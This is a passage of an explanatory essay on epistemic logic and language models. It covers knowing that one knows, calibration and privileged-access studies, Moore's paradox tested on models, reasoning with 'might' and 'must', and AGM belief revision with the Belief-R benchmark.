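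So at least one current model can usually identify when an inference like positive introspection holds, if the prompt spells out how the arrows work. This doesn't show which inferences it would make about James, since the prompts mention "accessible" worlds and never knowledge. When Andrieu and Sileo left out the rules about the arrows, the models' answers often fitted systems that have closure, with or without factivity, but neither introspection rule. In a separate trial, GPT-4.1 erred in the opposite direction. It inferred that because every world has an arrow to itself, whatever holds one step away must also hold two steps away. That amounts to deriving positive introspection from factivity. Magoo's tree is a counterexample, because every height has an arrow to itself, but Magoo knows that the tree is at most 716 inches tall without knowing that he knows it.

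Any fixed answer to the question about James would assume that either Hintikka or Williamson is right, so it would be better to vary the knower. Suppose James has just added up a bill and checked it twice, a dog knows that its owner is home, and Magoo knows that a tree is under 716 inches tall. A model that says all three know that they know is applying positive introspection mechanically. A model that says this only of James is at least responding to differences that philosophers consider relevant.

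Even then, a "no" might not be a mistake in reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when we ask someone who has said that p whether they *know* that p, we are usually asking them to check the claim against a higher standard. Asking whether they know that they know raises the standard again. A model that answers "James knows it" and then "No, he doesn't know that he knows" may have applied a stricter standard to the second question.

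### Confidence and privileged access

Researchers have paid much more attention to whether models know what they know. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that models could accurately estimate whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, according to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026). The models of 2022 are long out of date, but researchers still talk about models in this way. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model's "self-knowledge" as its ability to recognise what it knows and what it doesn't.

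The usual evidence for this ability is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration helps people decide whether to trust an answer, but it is weaker than KKp in several ways.

Calibration describes a whole set of answers, while KKp is about one particular p. A model that gets 70% of a test right and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't distinguish the answers it knows from its guesses. Confidence is also about whether p is true, not whether one knows it. Someone can be 99.9999% confident that her lottery ticket will lose, and be right, but many people would deny that she knows it before the draw. Calibration also doesn't require insight into one's own mind, since an outsider could be just as well calibrated about the model's answers by noticing which questions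 are hard.

To rule out self-reports that an outside observer could match, researchers look for privileged access, meaning information about a model that only that model has. *Looking Inward* (2024) counts a model as introspecting on a fact about itself only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, wouldn't report that fact. It reports that each model trained to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character, predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts did.

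The comparison is only fair if the two models are similar to begin with, as Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out. A model might predict itself better simply because another model was built differently. They therefore tested 21 open models, some of which were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The material included pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference in two ways:

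- **Directly**, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences.
- **By asking**, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

If models had privileged access, a model's answers would match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. The models could do the task, since both their answers and their probabilities usually favored the grammatical sentence, but the two agreed only weakly after correcting for chance.

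This is good evidence that a model's answers about grammar don't simply report the probabilities it uses to write. It is weaker evidence against KKp, because the questions were about the sentences, not the model. A person who answers "Is this sentence acceptable in English?" uses her knowledge of English without describing it. A more direct test would be to ask the model which of the two sentences it is more likely to write.

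### Whether models can tell when they will be right

Correctness is closer to knowledge than grammatical preference is, but the evidence conflicts on whether models have privileged access to the correctness of their own answers. Ashuach and colleagues describe research in 2025 as mostly counting against such access. Seo and colleagues found that much of the apparent success in predicting whether a model would be right came from superficial patterns in the questions. Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor trained on several models' past answers did about as well as predictors built for a single model.

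Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were misleading, because models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A signal that predicts whether Llama will be right therefore also predicts whether Qwen will. In their own tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

Researchers trained probes on a model's internal activity at the end of a question, before it had written anything, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activity. They then compared the two kinds of probe on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where the different model's own success is no guide to whether the first would succeed. The three main models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

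Across all questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. On questions where the models differed, it gave an advantage of about 5% on factual ones, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage grew in the later layers, which would make sense if the activity reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. There was still no advantage on mathematical questions, where any model can probably detect how hard a sum is from the sum itself.

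The advantage is small but real, and it concerns the relevant question of whether this particular model has this particular fact. It still falls short of KKp, because the prediction came from the probe rather than the model. To credit the model with knowing that it knows, we would want it to use this information, for instance by checking a source when the signal is weak.

Another finding from 2025 fits the argument against negative introspection well. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Chi and colleagues found that when a model gives a false answer because it has retrieved something false, its internal state looks the same as when it retrieves a truth. A model that has learned something false may therefore have no internal sign of the error, just as Mary's confidence outside the pharmacy gives her no clue that she is mistaken.

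### Saying "I don't know" and acting on it

A model can say "I don't know" without knowing that it lacks the answer, so the reply alone doesn't show that K¬Kp holds. A program that gives this reply to every question will be right whenever it lacks the answer. A model trained to be cautious may give it in response to medical questions that it could answer. In those cases K¬Kp is false, because the model does know p and only truths can be known. A model might also have learned to give this reply to certain kinds of question, such as those about next year's election results. That would be a sound policy, but the reply would depend on the kind of question rather than on a check of the model's own memory.

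The rule ¬Kp → K¬Kp is even more demanding, since it covers everything the model doesn't know. A model can more easily admit ignorance about an obscure village than recognise that it doesn't know something it is confidently wrong about. The rule requires both, so a single confident mistake breaks it. No person meets that standard, and it would be unreasonable to demand it of a language model.

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, used a task that depends less on a stock phrase. They asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, then checked whether the lists contained too much, too little or the right amount. To stop in the right place, a model needs some way to detect that it has nothing left to add. This ability appeared at different rates in models with different architectures, and the researchers suggest that it may be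 general.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models through their actions, which are harder to fake than words. Each model plays a character in a game where people come and go while others put objects into containers or move them. In the self-knowledge task, the model must name what is in a container at the end, and a correct answer earns its team a point. Before answering, it can ask a teammate, which deducts half a point, or pass, which deducts nothing. It should pass if it was in the room for the last change, and ask if it left while others stayed behind and could have changed something. Always asking or always passing would score 50%.

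Without reasoning, none of the models did notably better than that, including recent ones that matched people at judging what a teammate knew. With reasoning, several recent models reached the human level on the self-knowledge task too, and the best were nearly perfect on every task. The human comparison group had only ten people, and Ackerman used it mainly to check that the game made sense.

The failures without reasoning are striking because the same models could handle ignorance in someone else. But some of the models' errors could be bets encouraged by the scoring. Asking guarantees half a point, while passing earns a full point if nothing has changed. A player who thinks the contents are probably still the same should pass, even if she is aware that she doesn't know. People did well at the task, so most of them evidently didn't play that way.

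The successes also show only that a model can reason about a character's access to events, not that it can distinguish a fact it learned in training from one it never encountered. The player's ignorance follows from the written story, because you left while others stayed and so may have missed something. A reasoning model can work this out for "you" exactly as it would for James, without consulting its own memory. This is a real ability, and people often discover their own ignorance in the same way.

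Comparing two nearly identical models could help show whether a model's reports about its own knowledge depend on what it knows or only on the question. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that contain an obscure fact, and another copy on similar documents without it. Before either model tried to answer a question about that fact, researchers could ask both whether they knew the answer and let them pay to look it up. If the informed model usually said it knew and declined to pay, while the other usually said it didn't know and paid, the difference couldn't come from the question, because both models would have received the same one.

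## Sentences that can be true but not sensibly asserted

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The usual example today is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", and philosophers call such sentences Moorean. The puzzle is that they can be true, since it often rains without our noticing. The absurdity arises only when people talk about their own present beliefs, so it is fine to say "It is raining, but James doesn't believe that it is" or "It was raining, but I didn't believe that it was".

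A model with two worlds shows that the sentence is not a contradiction. Let p be "it is raining", and suppose that Mary is in a windowless basement and has no opinion about the weather. p is true at w1, the actual world, and false at w2. Mary's B-arrows run from each world to both worlds. Bp is false at w1 because one arrow from w1 leads to w2, so p ∧ ¬Bp is true at w1. The arrows also meet all the KD45 conditions, so Mary isn't breaking any of the usual rules for belief.

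### What nobody can believe or know

Although p ∧ ¬Bp can be true of Mary, she can't believe it if her beliefs obey closure, consistency and positive introspection (Bp → BBp):

1. Suppose that B(p ∧ ¬Bp).
2. A conjunction implies both of its parts, so by closure Bp and B¬Bp.
3. By positive introspection, Bp implies BBp.
4. Mary therefore believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which breaks the consistency rule.

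The proof doesn't cover people who are wrong about their own minds, like Kate, whose therapist has convinced her that she doesn't trust her mother. Kate believes that her mother is trustworthy, but she also believes that she doesn't believe it. If she combined these into a single belief, it would be a Moorean belief.

"It is raining, but I don't know that it is" has the form p ∧ ¬Kp. This can also be true, but nobody can know it about themselves:

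1. Suppose that K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. By closure, Kp.
3. By factivity, p ∧ ¬Kp is true, so ¬Kp.
4. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other.

This proof uses neither introspection rule, so people on both sides of the dispute about introspection can accept it. James, standing in the rain, can know that it is raining and that Mary doesn't know it, but Mary can't know both things herself.

If we read K as "somebody at some time knows", the proof also shows that anyone who holds that every truth can be known has to accept that every truth is actually known by somebody at some time. If there were a truth p that nobody ever knew, then p ∧ ¬Kp would be true, but nobody could know it. Logicians call this result Fitch's paradox.

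### An announcement that makes itself false

Suppose James phones Mary, who is in the basement, and tells her, "It is raining, and you don't know it." Before the call, her K-arrows run from each world to both, so the sentence is true at w1, where it is raining, and false at w2, where it is not. We can treat the call as a truthful announcement and delete w2. The only arrow left runs from w1 to itself, so Mary now knows that it is raining. James's sentence was true when he said it, but telling her made the second half, "you don't know it", false. She has also learned that she didn't know about the rain before the call.

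In 1950 L. Jonathan Cohen defined a pragmatic paradox as a statement made false by being uttered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, he applied this to a teacher who tells a class there will be a surprise test next week. The encyclopedia objects that the students learn only that there will be a test, and can still be surprised by the day. That objection doesn't apply to James's sentence, and it wouldn't apply to the teacher's if she announced, "The test is on Friday, and you don't know that it is."

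James's call would make a good test question for a language model because what he told Mary was true when he began to speak but isn't true afterwards. A model that treated a truthful announcement as permanently true would give the wrong answer about whether it still held after the call.

### What asserting something commits a speaker to

Moore explained the absurdity by saying that people who assert something imply that they believe or know it. Mary implies that she believes it is raining when she asserts "It is raining", and then she denies believing it. Her denial contradicts what she implied, but it doesn't contradict the statement that it is raining.

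Many philosophers express this as a rule, or norm, for when people may assert something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion describes four main candidates. The last two columns of the table apply each norm to the whole sentence, assuming the usual rules for knowledge and belief.

| Norm | Assert p only if | "It's raining, but I don't believe it" | "It's raining, but I don't know it" |
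|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | you know p | Never allowed | Never allowed |
| Belief | you believe p | Never allowed | Allowed if you believe both halves |
| Justification | you are justified in believing p | Depends on what evidence can justify | Depends on what evidence can justify |
| Truth | p is true | Allowed when true | Allowed when true |

The knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson proposed, rules out both sentences. The belief norm rules out the one with "I don't know it" only if we add the principle that whoever believes p believes that they know p. Without that principle, a hesitant person can believe that it is raining and also believe that she doesn't know it.

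Williamson also argued that we shouldn't tell someone "Your ticket did not win" just because the odds are against it, and that "How do you know?" is a natural reply to an assertion. But "Are you sure?" is just as natural, and few people conclude that we may assert only what we are certain of. The knowledge norm also seems too strict. If a clock has stopped at 4.35 and you happen to look at it at 4.35, you don't know the time, but it seems fine to tell someone that it is 4.35.

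"It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is" also sounds odd. The knowledge norm can explain this if we assume positive introspection. To know the whole sentence, the speaker would have to know that it is raining. She would then also know that she knows it, which would make the second half of the sentence false. Williamson rejects positive introspection, so he can't explain the oddness this way.

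Jennifer Lackey's example of Stella, a teacher and firm creationist, is a problem for both the knowledge norm and the belief norm. Stella recognises that the evidence supports evolution, so she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. This seems proper for a teacher to assert, although she doesn't believe it.

Some philosophers accept that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, but see no need for a special norm of assertion. Others hold that the standard for assertion varies with context, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*. Graham (2023) argues in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* that the social norm we enforce requires neither knowledge nor truth. Mary's case is less controversial because she has no belief about the rain and no evidence of it, so the knowledge, belief and justification norms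 all forbid her to assert the Moorean sentence.

### How people and models judge Moorean sentences

*Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) reports six experiments with 600 participants, who found Moorean sentences like "It is raining, but I don't think that" less odd than contradictions like "It is raining, but it isn't", but odder than sentences like "It is raining, but it's okay". The order was the same when the speaker was ChatGPT. Moorean sentences seemed less odd when the first half could express someone else's point of view, as in "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", where the arrival time could come from a timetable.

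Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, carried out the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. They used 12 models: four from the Qwen 3.5 family, four called K2-Horizon, three from Gemma 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each ran with reasoning on and with it off. The researchers chose 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and turned each into three sentences:

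- **Coherent:** "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- **Moorean:** "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- **Contradictory:** "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

The prompt attributed the sentence to a speaker called Robin and asked whether it made sense. Overall, every model except Haiku with reasoning accepted coherent sentences most often, then Moorean ones, then contradictions, as people do. With reasoning, every family accepted Moorean sentences less often, but K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

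A model could get these results by remembering that "p, but I don't believe that" is a bad sentence. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the second half (for example, "but I don't think it is") or put other material between the two halves, such as a remark that another gate was closed too. No model family accepted the new versions more often than the original, though a few individual models did. This rules out memory for an exact string of words but not for a pattern, since every version still contained "but I don't believe" or "but I don't think".

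In the read-aloud test, the wording stayed the same but Robin was no longer asserting the first half. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is perfectly sensible, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. The table shows how much acceptance rose, in percentage points, compared with a version where Robin was making a comment of her own:

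| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting made models without reasoning somewhat more lenient in general, but this accounts for only 10 to 15 of the 40 points. Most of the models evidently responded to whether Robin asserted the first half of the sentence or read it out. I think this is the study's strongest evidence that they grasp what is wrong with a Moorean sentence.

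### Comparing each model's speaker with its listener

Zheng and colleagues then investigated whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what Robin would say. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how listeners interpret speakers. It has three steps:

1. A literal listener hears a sentence and considers every situation in which it is true.
2. A speaker prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to her actual situation.
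3. A pragmatic listener hears a sentence and considers the situations in which that speaker would have said it.

In symbols, the last step is L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s). After hearing sentence u, the listener gives situation s a probability proportional to its prior probability, P(s), times the probability that the speaker would say u in s, S(u | s).

Four situations show why literal truth is not enough:

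| Robin's situation | Is p true? | Her evidence | Her belief | Is the Moorean sentence literally true? | Should it be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | Yes | For p | p | No | No |
| No idea | Yes | None | None | Yes | No |
| Can't trust the evidence | Yes | For p | Not p | Yes | Yes |
| Reading "p" aloud | No | Against p | Not p | No | Yes |

A speaker who cared only about truth would use the Moorean sentence when she had no idea, and would never use it when reading aloud. Zheng and colleagues corrected this by limiting the speaker to sentences that a norm permits. When Robin reads aloud, for example, she may say "p" or the Moorean sentence. "p" is true in three of the four situations and the Moorean sentence in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. The framework predicts that she will say "p" 40% of the time and the Moorean sentence 60%.

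The third row is the controversial one. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with a glass skywalk. Robin has seen the inspection results and watched people cross, but she still expects the glass to give way. The justification norm, unlike the belief norm, lets her say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is", because she has evidence for the first half and is right about her own doubts.

The full experiment had 12 situations and four sentences: "p", "not p", "I don't know whether p" and the Moorean sentence. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation, and these ratings made up its "speaker". It separately rated how likely each situation was given that Robin had said a particular sentence, and these ratings made up its "listener".

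Most of the speakers followed the belief norm. In cases like the skywalk, they predicted that Robin would say it was *not* safe, against her own evidence. With one exception, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku speakers also ruled out the Moorean sentence there. Yet as listeners, many of the same models treated that situation as a possible reason for saying it. Among the situations where a family's speakers ruled out the Moorean sentence, this mismatch occurred in 27 to 58% with reasoning and 2 to 34% without.

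There is a mismatch, but these rates exaggerate it because they reduce graded ratings to "would say it" or "wouldn't say it". Haiku with reasoning gave Robin a 7% chance of using the Moorean sentence in a skywalk-like case, which counted as "wouldn't say it". As a listener, it gave that situation a probability of 15%. If we put Haiku's speaker ratings into the formula and treat the 12 situations as equally likely beforehand, the listener should have given it about 9%, so 15% was only moderately too high.

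### Recalling the rule and respecting it

Many of the models evidently recognised the puzzle. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in over 89% of their reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. Zheng and colleagues also used another language model to sort 1,741 traces by the kinds of reasoning they contained. Across all families, 47% named Moore's paradox and 48% stated that sincere assertion implies belief. When the prompt gave no context, the models inferred the answer "No" from such a rule in 70% of the traces. In the skywalk and read-aloud cases, the models usually accepted the sentence by reinterpreting it, for example as Robin's report of what was in her notes. No trace used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert.

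Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

A model can respect a rule while recalling it from memory. A philosophy student who rejects Robin's sentence by citing Moore has given a good reason. But a model should apply the rule only where it holds. The rule that sincere assertion implies belief is about speakers, and most of the models correctly didn't apply it when Robin was only reading. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a clearer failure to limit a rule, in which models uniformly treated "if" as "if and only if". That reading is wrong for "If you're hungry, there are biscuits in the tin", because the biscuits are there whether or not you're hungry.

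Haiku's answers about the skywalk are harder to judge. They all cited the rule, and about half rejected Robin's sentence. These rejections are correct under the belief norm, though Zheng and colleagues count them as errors. Haiku's own speaker mostly followed that norm, so it would be fairer to criticise Haiku for accepting the sentence in the other half.

All these questions are about Robin, so they test attribution, but a model's own answers can be Moorean too. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The user asks whether it believes this, and it replies that it is an AI and has no beliefs. Together, the two replies amount to "Berlin is the capital of Germany, but I don't believe that it is". Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can assert anything. If it can't, its answers are more like Robin's reading aloud, and the two replies don't clash.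 But participants in Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández's experiments didn't make this allowance for ChatGPT, and users probably won't either.

### "Might" and "must"

"It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds even worse than Moore's example. On the possible-worlds account, "it might not be raining" means that some world compatible with what we know has no rain. If the knowledge is the speaker's, this is ¬Kp, and the whole sentence is p ∧ ¬Kp again. But the philosopher Seth Yalcin noticed in 2007 that the two sentences behave differently when we suppose them instead of asserting them. "Suppose it is raining and I don't know it" is fine, while "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" is still bad. He called sentences like the second epistemic contradictions. The difference suggests that "might" doesn't simply mean "for all I know".

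Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on inferences with "might", "must" and "if", but not on epistemic contradictions. Alongside ordinary sentences, they used nonsense ones such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that factual knowledge wouldn't help. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, got 89.5% of the uncontroversial inferences right without step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the models made the basic mistake of inferring from "the keys must be upstairs or downstairs" that either they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs. This doesn't follow, because we may not know which. In the logic of knowledge, K(p ∨ q) doesn't imply Kp ∨ Kq.

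The most revealing result involved a dog called Fido and two nearly identical arguments:

- Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. It's not the case that he must be in the garden. So he is inside.
- Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. He might not be in the garden. So he is inside.

If we translate "must" as K, both arguments are valid. Ordinary speakers reject both, because the premises sound true even when we don't know where Fido is. Many models accepted the "not the case that he must" version and rejected the "might not" version. Yet they also agreed that "might not" implies "not must", and if that is right, the "might not" version is valid whenever the other one is. So their answers fitted neither epistemic logic nor ordinary judgement. Even the GPT-4 models did this, and they often stayed inconsistent when all the questions came in one conversation.

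Those models are now old, although Holliday and colleagues later added data for OpenAI's o1 to their public files. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, ran a related test with "might", "probably" and "must" on 29 mostly newer models. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "Yes" was right and questions where "No" was right, and took the lower figure as its score. Only nine models scored above the 50% expected from guessing. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57%.

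These scores are weak evidence of how well current models understand "might", because Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or down wherever they could and phrased half of the main questions negatively. Average accuracy on "Does it not follow that…?" was only 29%, but many English speakers would answer "Yes" to mean that it does follow, which the answer key marks as wrong. With affirmative questions, Gemma 4 31B accepted 98% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones, and the figures for Opus 4.7 were 89% and 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid inferences but rejected only 65% of the invalid ones.

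Yalcin's examples would make a harder test, because a model couldn't pass it just by recognizing that a sentence is odd. The model would have to reject both "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" and "It is raining and it might not be raining" as assertions, but accept only the first after "Suppose".

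## Changing beliefs when new information arrives

When James phones Mary in her basement to tell her that it is raining, she can add this to her beliefs because she had no opinion about the weather. It is harder to say what she should do when new information contradicts her beliefs. The standard theory of such changes is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM describes rational change, so according to *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026), people who break its rules are being irrational and don't refute it.

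### Three operations

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from it. Textbooks often call this set K, but calling it S avoids confusion with the knowledge operator. One objection is that nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives Isaac Levi's answer to this objection, which is that S contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

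A belief set can change in three ways:

- **Expansion**, S + p, adds p and whatever follows from p together with S. It removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, S ÷ p, removes p without adding ¬p, so the agent ends up with no opinion about p.
- **Revision**, S * p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the beliefs consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

S * p = (S ÷ ¬p) + p.

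To revise by p, the agent first stops believing ¬p and then adds p. If she never believed ¬p, the first step changes nothing.

AGM has eight postulates for revision, and the last row of the table combines two of them. In the table, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | S * p contains all its consequences | The agent believes whatever follows from her new beliefs |
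| Success | p ∈ S * p | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | S * p ⊆ S + p | She adds only p and what follows from p and her old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ S, then S * p = S + p | If p contradicts nothing she believes, she gives nothing up |
| Consistency | S * p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory p can make her beliefs inconsistent |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then S * p = S * q | Only the content of the information matters, not its wording |
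| Supplementary postulates | If ¬q ∉ S * p, then S * (p ∧ q) = (S * p) + q | If q fits what she believes after learning p, learning both together has the same result as learning p and then adding q |

### Choosing what to give up

Suppose Mary believes that it is Saturday, that it is before six o'clock, and that the pharmacy stays open until six on Saturdays. These beliefs imply that the pharmacy is open, but she walks there and finds it shut.

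By success, she must now believe that it is shut, and by consistency she can't keep all three of her old beliefs. If she gives up just one, the other two determine what she concludes:

| Mary gives up | She concludes |
|---|---|
| "It is Saturday" | It is some other day |
| "It is before six" | It is six or later |
| "The pharmacy stays open until six on Saturdays" | The pharmacy has different hours |

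In the second row, Mary first contracts by "The pharmacy is open". That sentence would still follow from the other three if she removed it alone, so she also drops "It is before six". She now has no opinion about the time. Then she adds that the pharmacy is shut, which, together with the day and the opening hours, implies that it is six or later.

The postulates allow all three choices. They also allow Mary to conclude only that at least one of her three beliefs was false. Gärdenfors suggested that agents should give up the beliefs that are least useful for explanation and inquiry, so a scientist would normally question a single observation before a law of nature. He called beliefs that are harder to give up more *entrenched*.

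We can also describe the choice with possible worlds. Mary ranks the worlds by how plausible she finds them, and she believes whatever is true at all the most plausible ones. When she learns p, she considers only the worlds where p is true and believes whatever is true at all the most plausible of those. If she suspects that her watch is slow, the most plausible worlds where the pharmacy is shut are those where it is after six. A way of revising beliefs satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when it comes from some ranking of this kind.

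James could share all of Mary's beliefs and still draw a different conclusion from the locked door, because he trusts his watch more than the opening hours. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, use a similar case to argue that a set of sentences does not fully describe an agent's state of mind. It leaves out how firmly she holds each belief, which determines which beliefs she gives up when new information contradicts them.

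AGM also leaves out beliefs about one's own beliefs, and adding them causes a problem. Before James's call, Mary has no opinion about whether it is raining and, by negative introspection, believes that she doesn't believe it is. His news that it is raining contradicts none of her beliefs, so vacuity requires her to keep them all, and success requires her to believe that it is raining. She therefore believes both that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is, which is the Moorean belief that the usual rules forbid.

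### What learning can do to knowledge

When Mary finds the door locked, she gives up a false belief. She can't discover in the same way that something she *knew* was false, because only true things can be known (factivity). New information can only show that she never knew what she claimed to know.

In the possible-worlds models, too, knowledge of a plain fact survives a truthful announcement. If Mary knows a plain fact p, then p is true at every world her K-arrows reach. The announcement only deletes worlds, so p is still true at all those that remain. Friedman and Halpern describe a version of belief revision that relies on this, in which agents know whatever they observe. An agent's observations may contradict her beliefs but never her knowledge, so she can't observe p and later observe ¬p.

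Misleading evidence can still make someone lose knowledge. If a practical joker hangs a "Closed" sign on the open pharmacy, Mary may stop believing that it is open. By the bridge rule, she then no longer knows that it is open, even though it still is.

### When the world has changed

Revision corrects beliefs about an unchanged situation, while update tracks a situation that has changed. Friedman and Halpern illustrate the difference in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* with a database that places table 7 in office 1 and then receives the entry "Table 7 is in office 2". The old entry may have been wrong, which calls for revision, or someone may have moved the table, which calls for update. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed separate postulates for update in 1991.

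The difference matters even when the new information doesn't contradict existing beliefs. Suppose Mary believes that either the desk lamp or the floor lamp is on, but not both, and has no idea which.

- **Revision:** James looks into the room and tells her that the desk lamp is on. She should conclude that the floor lamp is off.
- **Update:** James tells her that he has just made sure the desk lamp is on. If it was already on, the floor lamp is off. If it wasn't, the floor lamp was on and still is. So Mary should have no opinion about the floor lamp.

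In the second case she gives up the belief that exactly one lamp is on, even though it was compatible with "the desk lamp is on". This violates Vacuity if the change is a revision, but it is correct for an update, which changes each possible world separately and then collects the results.

Friedman and Halpern add that belief revision can also handle a changing world, as long as each sentence specifies the time it describes. Switching off a desk lamp makes "The desk lamp is on" false, but doesn't affect the truth of "The desk lamp was on at noon." A test of belief revision should therefore make clear whether the new information corrects the old or describes a change in the world.

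### Several changes in a row

AGM specifies what Mary believes after one revision but not how she then ranks the less plausible worlds. That ranking affects the next revision only if the new information contradicts her revised beliefs. If the information is consistent with them, the supplementary postulates already determine the result.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl illustrated the problem with an animal that looks like a bird, so we believe it is one. Then we see that it is red, and an expert tells us that it is a mammal. We should surely still believe that it is red. But we lose that belief under Craig Boutilier's method, which changes the plausibility ranking as little as possible. When we learn that the animal is red, the method moves only the most plausible red worlds to the top, and in those worlds the animal is a bird. Red and non-red mammals remain equally plausible, so once we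 rule out birds, we have no opinion about the color.

Darwiche and Pearl's method raises or lowers whole groups of worlds at once. In the table, 0 means most plausible:

| World | At first | After "It is a bird" | After "It is red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird of another color | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red mammal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mammal of another color | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the expert rules out the first two rows, the red mammal is the more plausible of the remaining two, so we still believe that the animal is red. Darwiche and Pearl also proposed four extra postulates for repeated revision, but Boutilier's method satisfies those too, so they don't rule out its answer about the bird. Testers still have no agreed set of rules for marking a long conversation in which later facts contradict earlier ones.

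### Keeping a conclusion when nothing contradicts it

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test for language models adapted from an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. In one item, the model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one to finish. It follows that she will study late. One version then adds that she will study late if the library stays open, and the answer key requires the model to revise its conclusion to say that she may or may not study late. The other version instead adds that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, and the model should keep its conclusion.

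Five people judged each item, and Wilie and colleagues kept only those on which at least four agreed. They tested about 30 models and averaged each model's accuracy on items that required changing a conclusion with its accuracy on items that didn't. The best models of 2024 averaged about 50%, and those that did better on one kind of item tended to do worse on the other. A program that always kept its first conclusion, or always gave it up, would also average 50%. Asking models to reason step by step didn't significantly help.

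These scores provide little evidence about AGM, because the answer key conflicts with vacuity. The sentence about the library staying open contradicts nothing and already follows from the conclusion. If she will study late, then she will study late if the library stays open. Read literally, this third premise gives the agent no new information, so the agent should not change any beliefs.

People change their answer because they take the sentence as a hint that the library may be shut and that she can't study there if it is. That is a sensible interpretation, but the question is what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true. A model that kept its conclusion may have missed the hint, or it may have answered the literal question correctly. Belief-R mainly tests whether models interpret conditionals as people do. It never presents a contradiction, so it doesn't test which beliefs a model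 gives up to restore consistency.

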